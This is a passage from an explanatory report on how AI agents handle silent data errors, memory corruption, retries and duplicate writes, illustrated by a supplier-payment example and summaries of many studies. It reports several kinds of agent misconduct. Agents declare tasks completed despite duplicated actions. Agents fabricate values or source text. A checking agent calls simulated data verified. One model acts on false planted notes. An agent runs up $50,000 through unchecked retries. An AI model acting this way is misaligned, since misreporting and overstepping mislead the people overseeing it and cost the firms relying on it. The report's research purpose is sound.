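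The newest models handle obvious errors well. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents create issues and reports in GitLab, a widely used platform for software projects, while requests failed or responses went missing. In one set of experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case for which there was a result. But most of these faults were obvious, and the prompt supplied the exact text to write, so the agents had little opportunity to copy a wrong value. We can therefore infer little from these results about what the same models would do with the misaligned workbook.

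### Do warnings and extra reasoning help?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether warning models about possible errors helps. When Sun and colleagues told models that the calculator could be wrong and asked them to verify its output, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, rose from 86% to 89%. Kraishan gave the two Claude models a similar instruction, to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of silent errors stayed about the same, at 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

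Kraishan suggests that a general warning loses its force when an agent is busy with a longer plan. That can't be the whole explanation, because a warning did help in another set of multi-step tasks. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models with and without a prompt that told them about possible failures. These are the success rates for two of them when the fault affected only the first call:

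| Model | No fault | Explicit error | Silent error | Silent error, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 6% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 7% | 43% |

The kind of error may explain some of the disagreement. The silent errors that Zhu and colleagues describe include impossible values, such as a negative number of items in stock. A warned agent can recognise these without any other information, just as it can redo a sum. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction never to make up values reduced fabrications from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with most of the drop after explicit errors. It didn't help after partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that thinks it has all the rows doesn't think it is making anything up.

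Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a correct result either. *RITE* asked three models to consider whether each tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and called the affected tool again more often, but two models' success rates improved only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't improve at all. Some agents fetched the right value and then replaced it with a guess. One recovered the correct start and end times of a live stream, then assumed the warm-up lasted ten minutes and picked the wrong final comment.

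The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Across all four faults, the reasoning models Kraishan tested treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but reached the fault-free end state about equally often. The gap in noticing problems was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, and could be due to chance for DeepSeek. An agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it. This may have disadvantaged reasoning models if they did some of their checking before they replied.

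By contrast, when RetryRealistic stopped its agents from writing out any reasoning before each action, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% after partial data. The two results are compatible because Kraishan compared ordinary models with models that deliberate longer, while RetryRealistic compared some written reasoning with none. Briefly reasoning about a result seems to help, but there is no sign that longer deliberation helps more.

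### From wrong answers to wrong writes

Researchers introduced almost all of these errors on purpose. The experiments can therefore measure how often agents miss a wrong value, but not how often they encounter one. The choice of errors also affects the results, since a negative stock count is much easier to spot than two swapped supplier amounts.

Software projects provide some evidence on mistakes that nobody planted. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests to change the same program. Each request started a new conversation, so agents saw their own earlier mistakes as inherited code. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of test failures. Five models, including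 GPT-6 Astra, also reviewed finished code and were right only 53% of the time about whether it worked. These results come from code rather than payment lists, but they suggest that the newest models also build on errors that nobody points out.

*StateWise* (2026) examined 100 sampled agent sessions and found 40 cases in which an agent appeared to act on an old record despite evidence against it. The cases had visible consequences, but a model selected the candidates before the researchers checked them.

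Most of the experiments also grade answers or completed tasks, which can hide a wrong write. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used faults copied from real incidents. Wrong values spread in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could track them, and about two-thirds of those runs still counted as successes. A payment agent graded only on whether it paid four suppliers would pass even if two payments were for the wrong amount.

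*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a fairly recent model, redirected six file links to an outdated folder. The agent had inherited false notes claiming that it had earlier approved the wrong targets for the links, and that they should point to that folder. The work order and the company's policy showed that the existing folder was current, and a file in the other folder described its contents as outdated. The researchers had written the notes as an accusation, which may have put more pressure on the agent than an ordinary stale record would. In both harnesses they tested, the agent read the evidence and still redirected all six links, even though in one it explicitly reported that the new targets were outdated.

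## How the error reaches later steps, other agents and outside systems

After Monday's payment run, the agent might save a note that Birch Paper gets $31,900, pass the figure to another agent that forecasts the firm's cash, and record the payment in the accounts. If the clerk corrects the workbook on Tuesday, all three copies will still be wrong.

### A wrong record in memory

Many agents keep an external *memory*, a searchable store of short records from earlier sessions. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in such a memory and traced them through to the assistant's answers. The assistant holds long conversations that include pictures. It writes a record after each turn, merges it with any older record about the same thing, and retrieves a few records when asked a question.

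The researchers chose questions that the assistant answered correctly, then altered the records behind those answers. They either removed the fact the question needed or replaced it with a plausible wrong value, which they call a *distortion*. They let the rest of the conversation run, including all later merges, and asked the question again. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they also repeated each test with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences.

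| Planted error | Cases | Error still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Missing fact | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |

A wrong value did more damage than a missing one, probably because a missing value can prompt the assistant to look elsewhere. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the assistant quoted the altered record as evidence.

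Distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when no other record or picture supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when something else did. The overall increase was 43 points, so somewhat more than half of the cases must have had no other supporting evidence. The 45% therefore depends on this benchmark's mix of questions. For an agent with only one record per supplier, the increase would probably be closer to 68 points.

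The experiment doesn't measure how often memories go wrong, because the researchers kept only edits that made the altered records give a wrong answer. The same Qwen model also ran the memory, made the edits and judged the answers, so its weaknesses could have affected all three.

Jiang and colleagues also examined errors that arose without tampering. A smaller version of their assistant answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly, and they traced 394 of these failures to the stage where they began. Of those 394, 62% began before the assistant started to answer: 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing the record and 10% in updating it.

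Their repair system, also called MemDoctor, has the model work backward from its answer and check the memory for each fact it needed. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%, correcting 94 wrong answers but making 44 right ones wrong. Distortions were hard to diagnose. Without a hint that its answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two-thirds of them. With the hint, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record appeared to support the answer.

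### One wrong argument

An agent can also look something up with a wrong value. If it copies the wrong supplier number into a search, the search succeeds and returns another supplier's bank details. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage one wrong argument in a tool call does. The agents handled requests about weather, calendars and medical records. Before an agent's first tool call ran, a program changed one argument to another valid-looking value, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's number, or a date 180 days off. The agent received the result of the altered call and continued. Gurram compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

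Across 1,085 pairs and seven mostly older models, tampering raised the share of runs that ended wrong from 52.4% to 74.5%. The failure rate without tampering was already high, partly because the prompt named the tools but didn't list their parameters. A wrong argument can only spoil a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Relative to the 47.6% of runs that succeeded without tampering, the net loss was about 46%.

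The increase was 44.7 points among pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the tampering, so the figure isn't a clean causal estimate. It still fits the expectation that a wrong argument is most harmful when the tool accepts it.

Judges without the correct values missed most of this damage. On the same pairs, a panel of three language models found an increase of only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The panel compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a fluent report with another city's temperatures could pass. People who saw the same descriptions also made mistakes. Three annotators all agreed on 91 of 100 runs, but on the 85 that Gurram's program could check, their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18. Gurram then compared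 those 18 runs with the tools' correct results, which supported the program in 16 and the annotators in none, while two were ambiguous.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues started with 95 failed runs instead of planting errors, and traced each run back to the earliest fault that contributed to its failure. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, and most involved research questions that needed web searches, files or code.

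In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the fault appeared a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and reused it later. It typically began as one agent's belief, passed to another agent in a message, and then shaped an action.

In 68 runs (72%), something the agents had produced or received before the failure contradicted the error. In 60 of those runs (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input but had no effect. The agents never mentioned it in 41 of the 60. In the other 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

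Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 the agents responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, although four removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they fell into the same loop in a slightly different form.

These percentages apply only to failed runs. If an agent notices contrary evidence, corrects its belief and succeeds, its run isn't in the sample. Suppose contrary evidence turns up in 1,000 runs and agents use it to recover in 900 of them. A sample of failures would include only the other 100, and agents may have ignored the evidence in almost all of those. So we can't use the 88% to estimate how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. It is also unsurprising that no response in the sample fully removed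 an error, since a run with a complete repair would probably have succeeded.

The annotator was also a language model, a separate instance of Claude that read each run in full and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. Wang and colleagues have not measured how often human annotators would agree with it, but they could compare 88 of the runs with earlier human labels for the step that decided the failure. The step Claude marked as the start of the error was within one step of the human label in 52 runs. It was earlier in 37, which is reasonable because a fault can precede the decisive mistake, and later in 11, which is harder to explain.

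Some of the failures also had another cause. In 55% of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Those runs might have failed even if the agents had used the evidence better.

Most of the 95 faults were wrong decisions (40) or invented facts or results (25), and only two began in the files, databases or other outside systems that the agents used. The study is therefore better evidence on how a wrong belief affects later steps than on where wrong data comes from. In the larger collection, the failure came a median of 8.5 steps later in the 10 runs that began with a misread or ignored result, the closest match to a misread spreadsheet, compared with 5 steps in runs that began with an invention. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from that difference.

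Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show why the chance of repair matters in a long task. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, a run has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, that rises to about 60%. The rates are invented for illustration, but the model shows why silent errors are dangerous, since an error nobody knows about has almost no chance of being repaired.

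### Several agents and one mistake

Firms sometimes divide a task among several agents, which should help if one agent can catch another's mistakes. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of organising agents: a chain, a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters and answered questions that required facts from several documents. The researchers planted an error either in the agents' shared input or in one agent's input.

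Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points under a shared factual error, depending on how the agents were organised. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents were organised as a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they were organised as a feedback loop.

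Part of the gap is expected because a shared error reaches more agents. The gap still matters for the payment run because upstream data is usually shared. If three agents read column B and vote on what to pay Birch Paper, all three will vote for $31,900. Voting can protect the firm from one agent's mistake, but not from the clerk's misaligned paste.

Zhou and colleagues' *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of faulty messages between agents, also found that how the agents are organised matters. According to Wang and colleagues, a flat structure still completed 53% of its tasks when messages went wrong, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat structure did better because the right information could reach the agents by another path, much as other records protected the assistant in MemDoctor.

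Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error will spread from the behaviour of individual agents. Their model, REPA, estimates how strongly each agent passes on a change in its input. In a simplified version, each agent multiplies an error by a factor *m*. A chain of three agents with *m* = 0.5 passes on 0.5³, or about 13%, of the original error, while a chain with *m* = 1.5 more than triples it. The full version replaces *m* with a matrix because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another. When an agent receives several messages, the model adds their contributions.

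REPA's predictions of which setups would be most affected had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the agents in between. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions from ten areas such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the areas, and predictions of an error's size were sometimes poor. In another test, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it. REPA identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most, which may only be passing on another agent's mistake.

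### Which actions can be undone

None of the 95 failed runs changed an outside system, so they can't show what happens after a write. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, sort the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. Applied to the payment run, the categories look like this:

| Kind of write | Example | What remains after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent saves a draft payment for $31,900 | Nothing, if someone deletes the draft before it goes out |
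| Compensable | The agent pays Birch Paper $28,750 too much | Two transactions, a delay and perhaps bank fees, if Birch Paper returns the money |
| Irreversible | The agent emails Cedar Tools that its invoice is fully paid | Cedar Tools has read the email, and a correction can only follow it |

Whether an action is reversible or compensable depends partly on its circumstances. Deleting a row is reversible if the firm has a backup. A payment is compensable only if the recipient cooperates, as California's county education offices did, and the compensation itself can fail.

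The worst actions cannot be undone. On the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the role of outdated data is disputed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so nobody outside the inquiry can yet say whether outdated data led to the strike or what part, if any, the software played.

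Agent software often saves *checkpoints*, copies of an agent's working state that an operator can restore after a failure. If the operator restores a checkpoint from just before the payment run, the agent loses its record of having paid anyone, but the money has still left the bank, so the agent may pay all four suppliers again. Wu and colleagues demonstrated a double payment of this kind in *Safe to Resume?*, a study of five agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues describe.

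Restoring a checkpoint doesn't correct a wrong source either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

### How a retry can pay twice

A payment can also go out twice without a restore. Suppose the agent sends a payment request and the connection times out. The bank may never have received the request, it may have paid but its reply got lost, or the request may still be in transit and the bank will pay in a minute. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

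Sah and colleagues tested the lost reply with two small Llama models on 12 office workflows. Without faults, the agents completed 83.5% of the trials. When the reply to a successful write went missing, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Software that simply sent the request again duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. In five workflows, the receiving service had no protection against repeated requests, and simple resending produced a duplicate in all 400 trials.

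Stronger models handle a lost reply much better, as Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found. Li tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a sandbox with simulated billing, email, ticketing and other services. The instructions told them to perform every action exactly once. These are the results for the six strongest models:

| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate |
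|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in transit, and the service carried it out 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Before retrying after a timeout, these models usually checked whether the action had already happened. This check works when the action went through and only the reply was lost. If the request is still in transit, the check finds nothing, so the agent sends the request again and both go through. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

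Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of a request in transit if there is no limit on how late it can arrive. If the first request never arrives, the agent must eventually send another to finish its task. If the first request is only late, the agent sees exactly the same things up to that point, so it also sends another. When the first request then arrives, it produces a duplicate.

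Waiting helps when the delay is short and known. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a rule of waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that allowed for an hour's delay led to exactly one action in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, which lets a service discard duplicate requests. When Li let every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. But keys work only if the service supports them. When Sah and colleagues attached keys to all requests in their experiment, duplicates fell only from 53.3% to 45.4% of trials, because most of the services ignored the keys.

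In Li's experiment, when requests arrived late and agents reused the original key, none of 432 retries led to a duplicate. Agents made up a new key in only two retries, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action. A more common mistake was sending the first request without a key. This happened before 56 retries, 68% of which led to duplicates.

Agents seldom reported these duplicates, so a manager who read only their reports would miss most of them. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed.

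A key also doesn't correct a wrong amount, though it can ensure that Birch Paper gets the wrong $31,900 exactly once. If the clerk corrects the workbook between the first attempt and the retry, the agent will request $3,150 the second time. Li's simulated billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. If the agent uses a new key, the second payment goes through, and Birch Paper may receive both sums.

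### A null value and 15,000 calls

Retries can do damage even when the original error is obvious. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. A financial-services company had an agent that looked for anomalies in its accounting ledger and could read and change the internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the ledger should have had either data or a proper blank. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed.

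The agent kept trying to correct the record. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live business transactions, all without an attacker's involvement.

Unlike the Birch Paper figure, this error was obvious, because the tool had failed. The agent evidently responded to the failure, but its response caused the damage. Each paid call was also a write, because it added to a bill. If the agent had accepted a blank and moved on, the company might have had one wrong entry in its ledger. Churchill's account doesn't identify the company or explain which transactions the agent disrupted, so we can't tell whether any customer paid or received a wrong amount.

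### When a copy looks like confirmation

After the payment run, the firm's accounts show a payment of $31,900 to Birch Paper. A person or agent who checks the accounts against the workbook will find that they agree, because the payment amount came from the workbook. The agreement therefore adds no evidence that the firm owed the money.

Suppose two clerks separately type the same amount from an invoice, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 entries, and they will rarely make the same mistake, so matching figures are good evidence that the amount is right. But if the second clerk copies the first clerk's figure, the two always match, and about 1% of the matching pairs are wrong.

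The copied figure can also defeat a check that would have worked before. In the first week, Birch Paper's past payments would have made $31,900 look suspicious. Once the wrong payment is in that history, a second request for $31,900 matches the most recent payment, so an agent that compares each request only with the last payment will let it through.

Nobody has measured how often agents confirm their own errors in this way in payment systems. Jiang and colleagues planted only one error at a time, so their 45% doesn't include cases where the same wrong value had spread to several records. They expect such errors to be the hardest to diagnose, because checks against memory pass when all the records agree.

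An agent with permission to resolve discrepancies could copy the error into the accounts. Suppose the accounts still contain the correct invoice amount of $3,150, and the agent's task is to make the accounts and the workbook match. If it treats the workbook as the more recent source, it will change the $3,150 to $31,900. This will overwrite the firm's own evidence of the mistake, so the clerk will need the original invoice from Birch Paper to discover it.

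## Which checks stop a wrong write

The agent on the payment run did not test the workbook before it paid. Firms have many ways to test a workbook, most of them older than AI, but few would have stopped the two wrong payments.

| Check | What it needs | What happens to the swapped amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range rules | Limits for each column | Both pass, because they are ordinary amounts |
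| Control total | A total from the accounts system | Both pass, because the total is $56,210 either way |
| Freshness date | The time of the last update | Both pass, because the clerk updated the list on Friday |
| Provenance | A record of where each value came from | Both pass, though the record points to the original list |
| Reconciliation | The suppliers' invoices | It stops both |
| Preview of changes | A person who looks before the agent pays | It depends on how well the person knows the suppliers |
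| Spending limit | A ceiling for each payment or each day | A $20,000 ceiling stops Birch Paper's payment but not Cedar Tools' |
| Delayed release | A waiting period | Both go out unless someone finds the error in time |
| Sampling afterwards | Invoices for a few payments | Someone may find one after the money has gone |

### Rules that use only the amounts

A range rule might require every amount to be a positive number below $50,000. It would catch text in the amount column, a negative payment, and a lost decimal point that turns $8,760.00 into $876,000. Birch Paper's $31,900 and Cedar Tools' $3,150 would both pass.

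The firm could require approval for any payment above $20,000, which would hold the payment to Birch Paper. But when the list is correct, the same rule would hold the payment to Cedar Tools, so the approver gets one alert a week either way. The correct and swapped lists contain the same four amounts, so no rule that ignores the names can distinguish between them.

A control total has the same weakness. It catches a missing row, a duplicate or an extra digit, but swapping two amounts doesn't change their sum. The firm can fix this by including the supplier in the calculation. Suppose the suppliers are numbered 1 to 4, and the accounts system multiplies each amount by its supplier's number before adding them up. The correct list gives 149,440 and the workbook gives 120,690, which reveals the swap. The accounts system has to calculate its total from its own records, because a total calculated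 from the pasted list will always match the workbook's.

A separate range for each supplier, based on past payments, would also catch Birch Paper's $31,900, but it would sometimes stop a genuine large order. With the made-up rates in the earlier example of tenfold amounts, about one alarm in six would be false.

Spending and volume limits are better at containing damage than finding errors. The agent that ran up about $50,000 in charges because of a corrupted null value made more than 15,000 paid calls, at roughly $3.30 each. A limit of 500 calls an hour would have stopped it at around $1,700, even if nobody had foreseen the null value. The same limit would also interrupt an agent with a legitimate reason to make more calls.

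### Freshness and provenance

A freshness rule that rejects lists more than a week old would have accepted the workbook on Monday. It would help if the clerk replaced the list after the agent read it but before the agent paid. The simplest rule for that case is to stop whenever anything has changed, but many changes are unrelated to the payment.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harmless work such rules block. It uses 16 operations an agent might perform on computer systems, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting access. Between the agent's read and its write, another program changed something, which either made the write unsafe or did not affect it.

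| When the software blocks the write | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Runs that ended safely with the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| When anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| When the record has changed since the agent read it | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| When a stated requirement no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so a firm shouldn't expect these exact rates. The two stricter rules prevented every unsafe write, but fewer tasks were finished than with no rule. Checking specific requirements worked best, but only for requirements that somebody had written down. In five further tests, the danger was something no written requirement covered, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. The requirement check allowed all five unsafe writes,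 while the two stricter rules each stopped three.

The check also has to happen as part of the write. When the software checked first and wrote in a separate step, a change timed to land between the two steps made the write exactly as unsafe as it was with no check. The check adds negligible computing time, since a typical database check took less than a millisecond. A blocked agent can still cause trouble by trying again. When agents received only a notice that the record's version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe write after 48% of blocks. When they received the failed requirement and the current value, they did so after 1.6%. These agents ran on fairly small models, so stronger ones may respond better to a vague message.

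*Provenance* is the record of where a value came from, when, and what was done to it. For column B, it would correctly show that the clerk pasted the amounts from the accounts system on Friday afternoon, but it would not reveal the mistake. It mainly helps an investigator decide where to look next and recognize when two matching figures are copies of each other.

Provenance is better at exposing mistakes in the agent's own work. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. A reader who sees only the answer would have little reason to doubt it, but inspecting the query can reveal the mistake.

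Some systems use the source of information to decide what an agent may store. *MemTX* (2026) links each new memory record to its origin, then checks its evidence, its dates and whether it conflicts with existing records. A record normally needs a confidence score of at least 0.6, but one from a highly trusted source, such as a reliable data feed, is exempt. An export from the accounts system might well be exempt, so the clerk's misaligned figures could enter memory without reaching that score. The conflict check could catch them only if memory already contained another amount for the same supplier and date.

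Checking the log of tool calls can also catch an agent that never opened its source. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a model at the chipmaker Infineon that gave correct values for electronic components without reading their datasheets, and made up source text to go with them. A formatting setting had disabled its tools. The researchers wrote two rules that flag missing calls in the log. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 correct extractions. They also caught all 50 planted faults, but were certain to, because each fault removed the calls the rules check for. Nobody has measured how often the rules catch an agent that opens its source and still gives a wrong answer. They would not flag the payment agent, because it opened the workbook.

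### Matching each payment to an independent record

When the agent compares Birch Paper's $31,900 with the matching invoice for $3,150, it finds the error immediately. It finds Cedar Tools' error the same way. To do this, it needs access to the invoices and a reliable way to link each one to a row, such as an invoice number.

The independent record has to come from a point before the mistake. The accounts system would also work here, because the mistake arose after the figures left it. But if a clerk had typed an invoice wrongly into the accounts, the workbook and the accounts would agree on the wrong amount.

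An invoice can be wrong too, so many firms compare it with the purchase order (what they ordered) and the goods receipt (what arrived). *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes this *three-way match*. The agent has to check six invoices line by line and post only the ones that match fully. In one version, someone corrects a goods receipt during the task because the firm has rejected some units, so an invoice that matched no longer does. An agent that relied on the old receipt would pay for the rejected units.

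A comparison only tests the fields the agent has been told to compare, so matching amounts can also give false reassurance. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent finds that a $45,000 invoice equals the purchase order and treats the match as complete. The purchasing department's approval is still pending, and company policy requires its review above $25,000. The agent misses this because its instructions are out of date.

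Often there is no independent record to check against. In a reconciliation task in *JobBench* (2026), scanned originals exist for only 10 of 30 orders. For the rest, the agent has to compare the sales system with the accounting system and give the sales system priority. That comparison can't reveal a mistake that both systems share. Ye and Lin could check some datasheet claims about their components by physical measurement, but their equipment could test only 2 of 37.

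#### What a large-scale comparison costs

Since October 2025, European banks have had to offer a free independent check on transfers in euros, called verification of payee. The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name and account number match (Banco de España, *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, 2025). The answer is a match, a close match, no match, or that verification isn't possible.

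ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* reports that 60% of payee checks in Luxembourg gave a full match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% couldn't be completed. For France, Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports a full or partial match in 80% of 180 million transactions after one month. Most of Luxembourg's 14% were probably false alarms, since it's unlikely that one transfer in seven was going to the wrong party. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* mentions several harmless causes of a mismatch, including trade names, names cut short by a length limit, and accounts that collect money for somebody else.

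At Luxembourg's rate, a firm that pays 200 suppliers would have to look into about 28 mismatches, at least the first time. Firms that send payments in bulk can opt out of the check, and most do. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* gives monthly opt-in rates for October 2025 to January 2026 of 16% to 24% for files of ordinary transfers and 19% to 33% for files of instant ones. So an agent that pays suppliers in bulk may run without this check even where the bank offers it.

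The check seems to help with the errors it covers. In the UK, which introduced a similar service earlier, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) reports that accidental payments to the wrong account fell as banks adopted the service, though part of the evidence was anecdotal. But the check wouldn't have helped with the payment run, because Birch Paper's name matches its account and the bank has no record of what the firm owes.

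### A second look at the same source

If no independent record is available, an agent can still look again. ToxicBench, which Tao and Yin released in September 2026, tests how much this helps. It simulates ordinary errors, although they call the method "poisoning". No attacker is involved, and the altered results contain no instructions for the agent.

As in the earlier example of Store A and Store B, a program alters a tool's result on its way to the agent, while the source table stays correct. The tables are small, usually 3 to 12 rows. Depending on the task, the program might multiply a total, ignore a filter, swap two labels or supply an outdated description of a column. Tao and Yin ran each task with and without the alteration, using a GPT model in three common agent frameworks. These are the success rates on 118 tasks:

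| Framework | Correct results | Altered results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 points |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 points |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 points |

The true effect of a wrong result is larger, because in 14% to 26% of the runs with alterations, the agent never received an altered result. Some errors also did much more harm than others. Across three models and the same three frameworks, agents succeeded in 59% of runs when the program swapped labels but in 96% when it swapped the meanings of columns. Swapped labels most closely resemble the payment run, since every amount remains plausible.

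Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at the same 118 tasks. In the plain version, the agent started again from the original question without seeing its first answer. In another, it received that answer as an untrusted claim and had to check it against the source data. A third version added a checklist of items such as units, filters and column meanings. The software always used the second answer.

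| Method | Success with altered results | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt with an instruction to verify | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Instruction to verify, plus checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

Telling the agent to verify its answer appeared nearly useless partly because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. Two people graded answers to 20 tasks by hand, ten from the original set and ten new. By their grading, one attempt succeeded on 80% of the tasks, while a plain second attempt and the instruction to verify both succeeded on all of them. The automatic grader had given the instruction to verify only 80% on the same tasks. So a second attempt does help, but there is no sign that an explicit instruction to verify makes it more effective.

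When the data was correct, the instruction to verify also lowered the automatic grader's scores, by 5 points on numerical tasks and 8 on the others. If those scores were accurate, checking made some correct answers wrong. But the human graders found every answer in their sample of unaltered tasks correct, so the drop may also be a grading problem.

A plain retry worked so well because the program altered only the first suitable result, so the retry received correct data. Tao and Yin confirmed that getting correct data the second time matters, using 24 tasks about penguins, cars and bicycle hire. They gave the agent only wrong values on its first attempt, then controlled what it received next. With correct data, 48 of 48 fresh attempts succeeded, as did 47 of 48 reviews of the first attempt. When the data was still wrong, none of the 48 fresh attempts or 48 reviews succeeded.

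In another experiment, the program could also alter the results of later checks. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent carried out a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. Most of these agents had probably collected more bad evidence rather than ignored a correction. In 78 of the 101 runs, every relevant check also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the automatic analysis could identify the right answer in that data in only one run.

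The agent with the misaligned workbook is in the same position as the agents in the 48 attempts that received wrong data twice. Tao and Yin looked for a check against a different source in 133 ToxicBench tasks and found none, so the benchmark's gains from retrying are very weak evidence about errors in the source itself.

In *RITE*, among agents that noticed a wrong value, 66% completed the task if they called the affected tool again, compared with 39% if they didn't. But the researchers had set the tool to return correct data when an agent repeated the original call. For faults that persist, *RITE* suggests an independent source, a different tool or a human check.

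### Letting a person inspect each change

A preview lists the planned payments before the agent makes them, so someone who knows the suppliers can question the $31,900 payment to Birch Paper, especially if last month's payment appears beside it. A new employee who sees only the names and amounts has no more information than the agent.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested a related idea with PISTA, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. PISTA starts with a plan and a list of decisions that the user can edit, such as how to treat missing values. It then works in steps and pauses after it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the change and shows the formula, the cells it read and the cells it filled. The user can ask a question or request a correction to that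 step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

In an earlier trial with eight people, very small steps interrupted their work, and large ones were hard to check.

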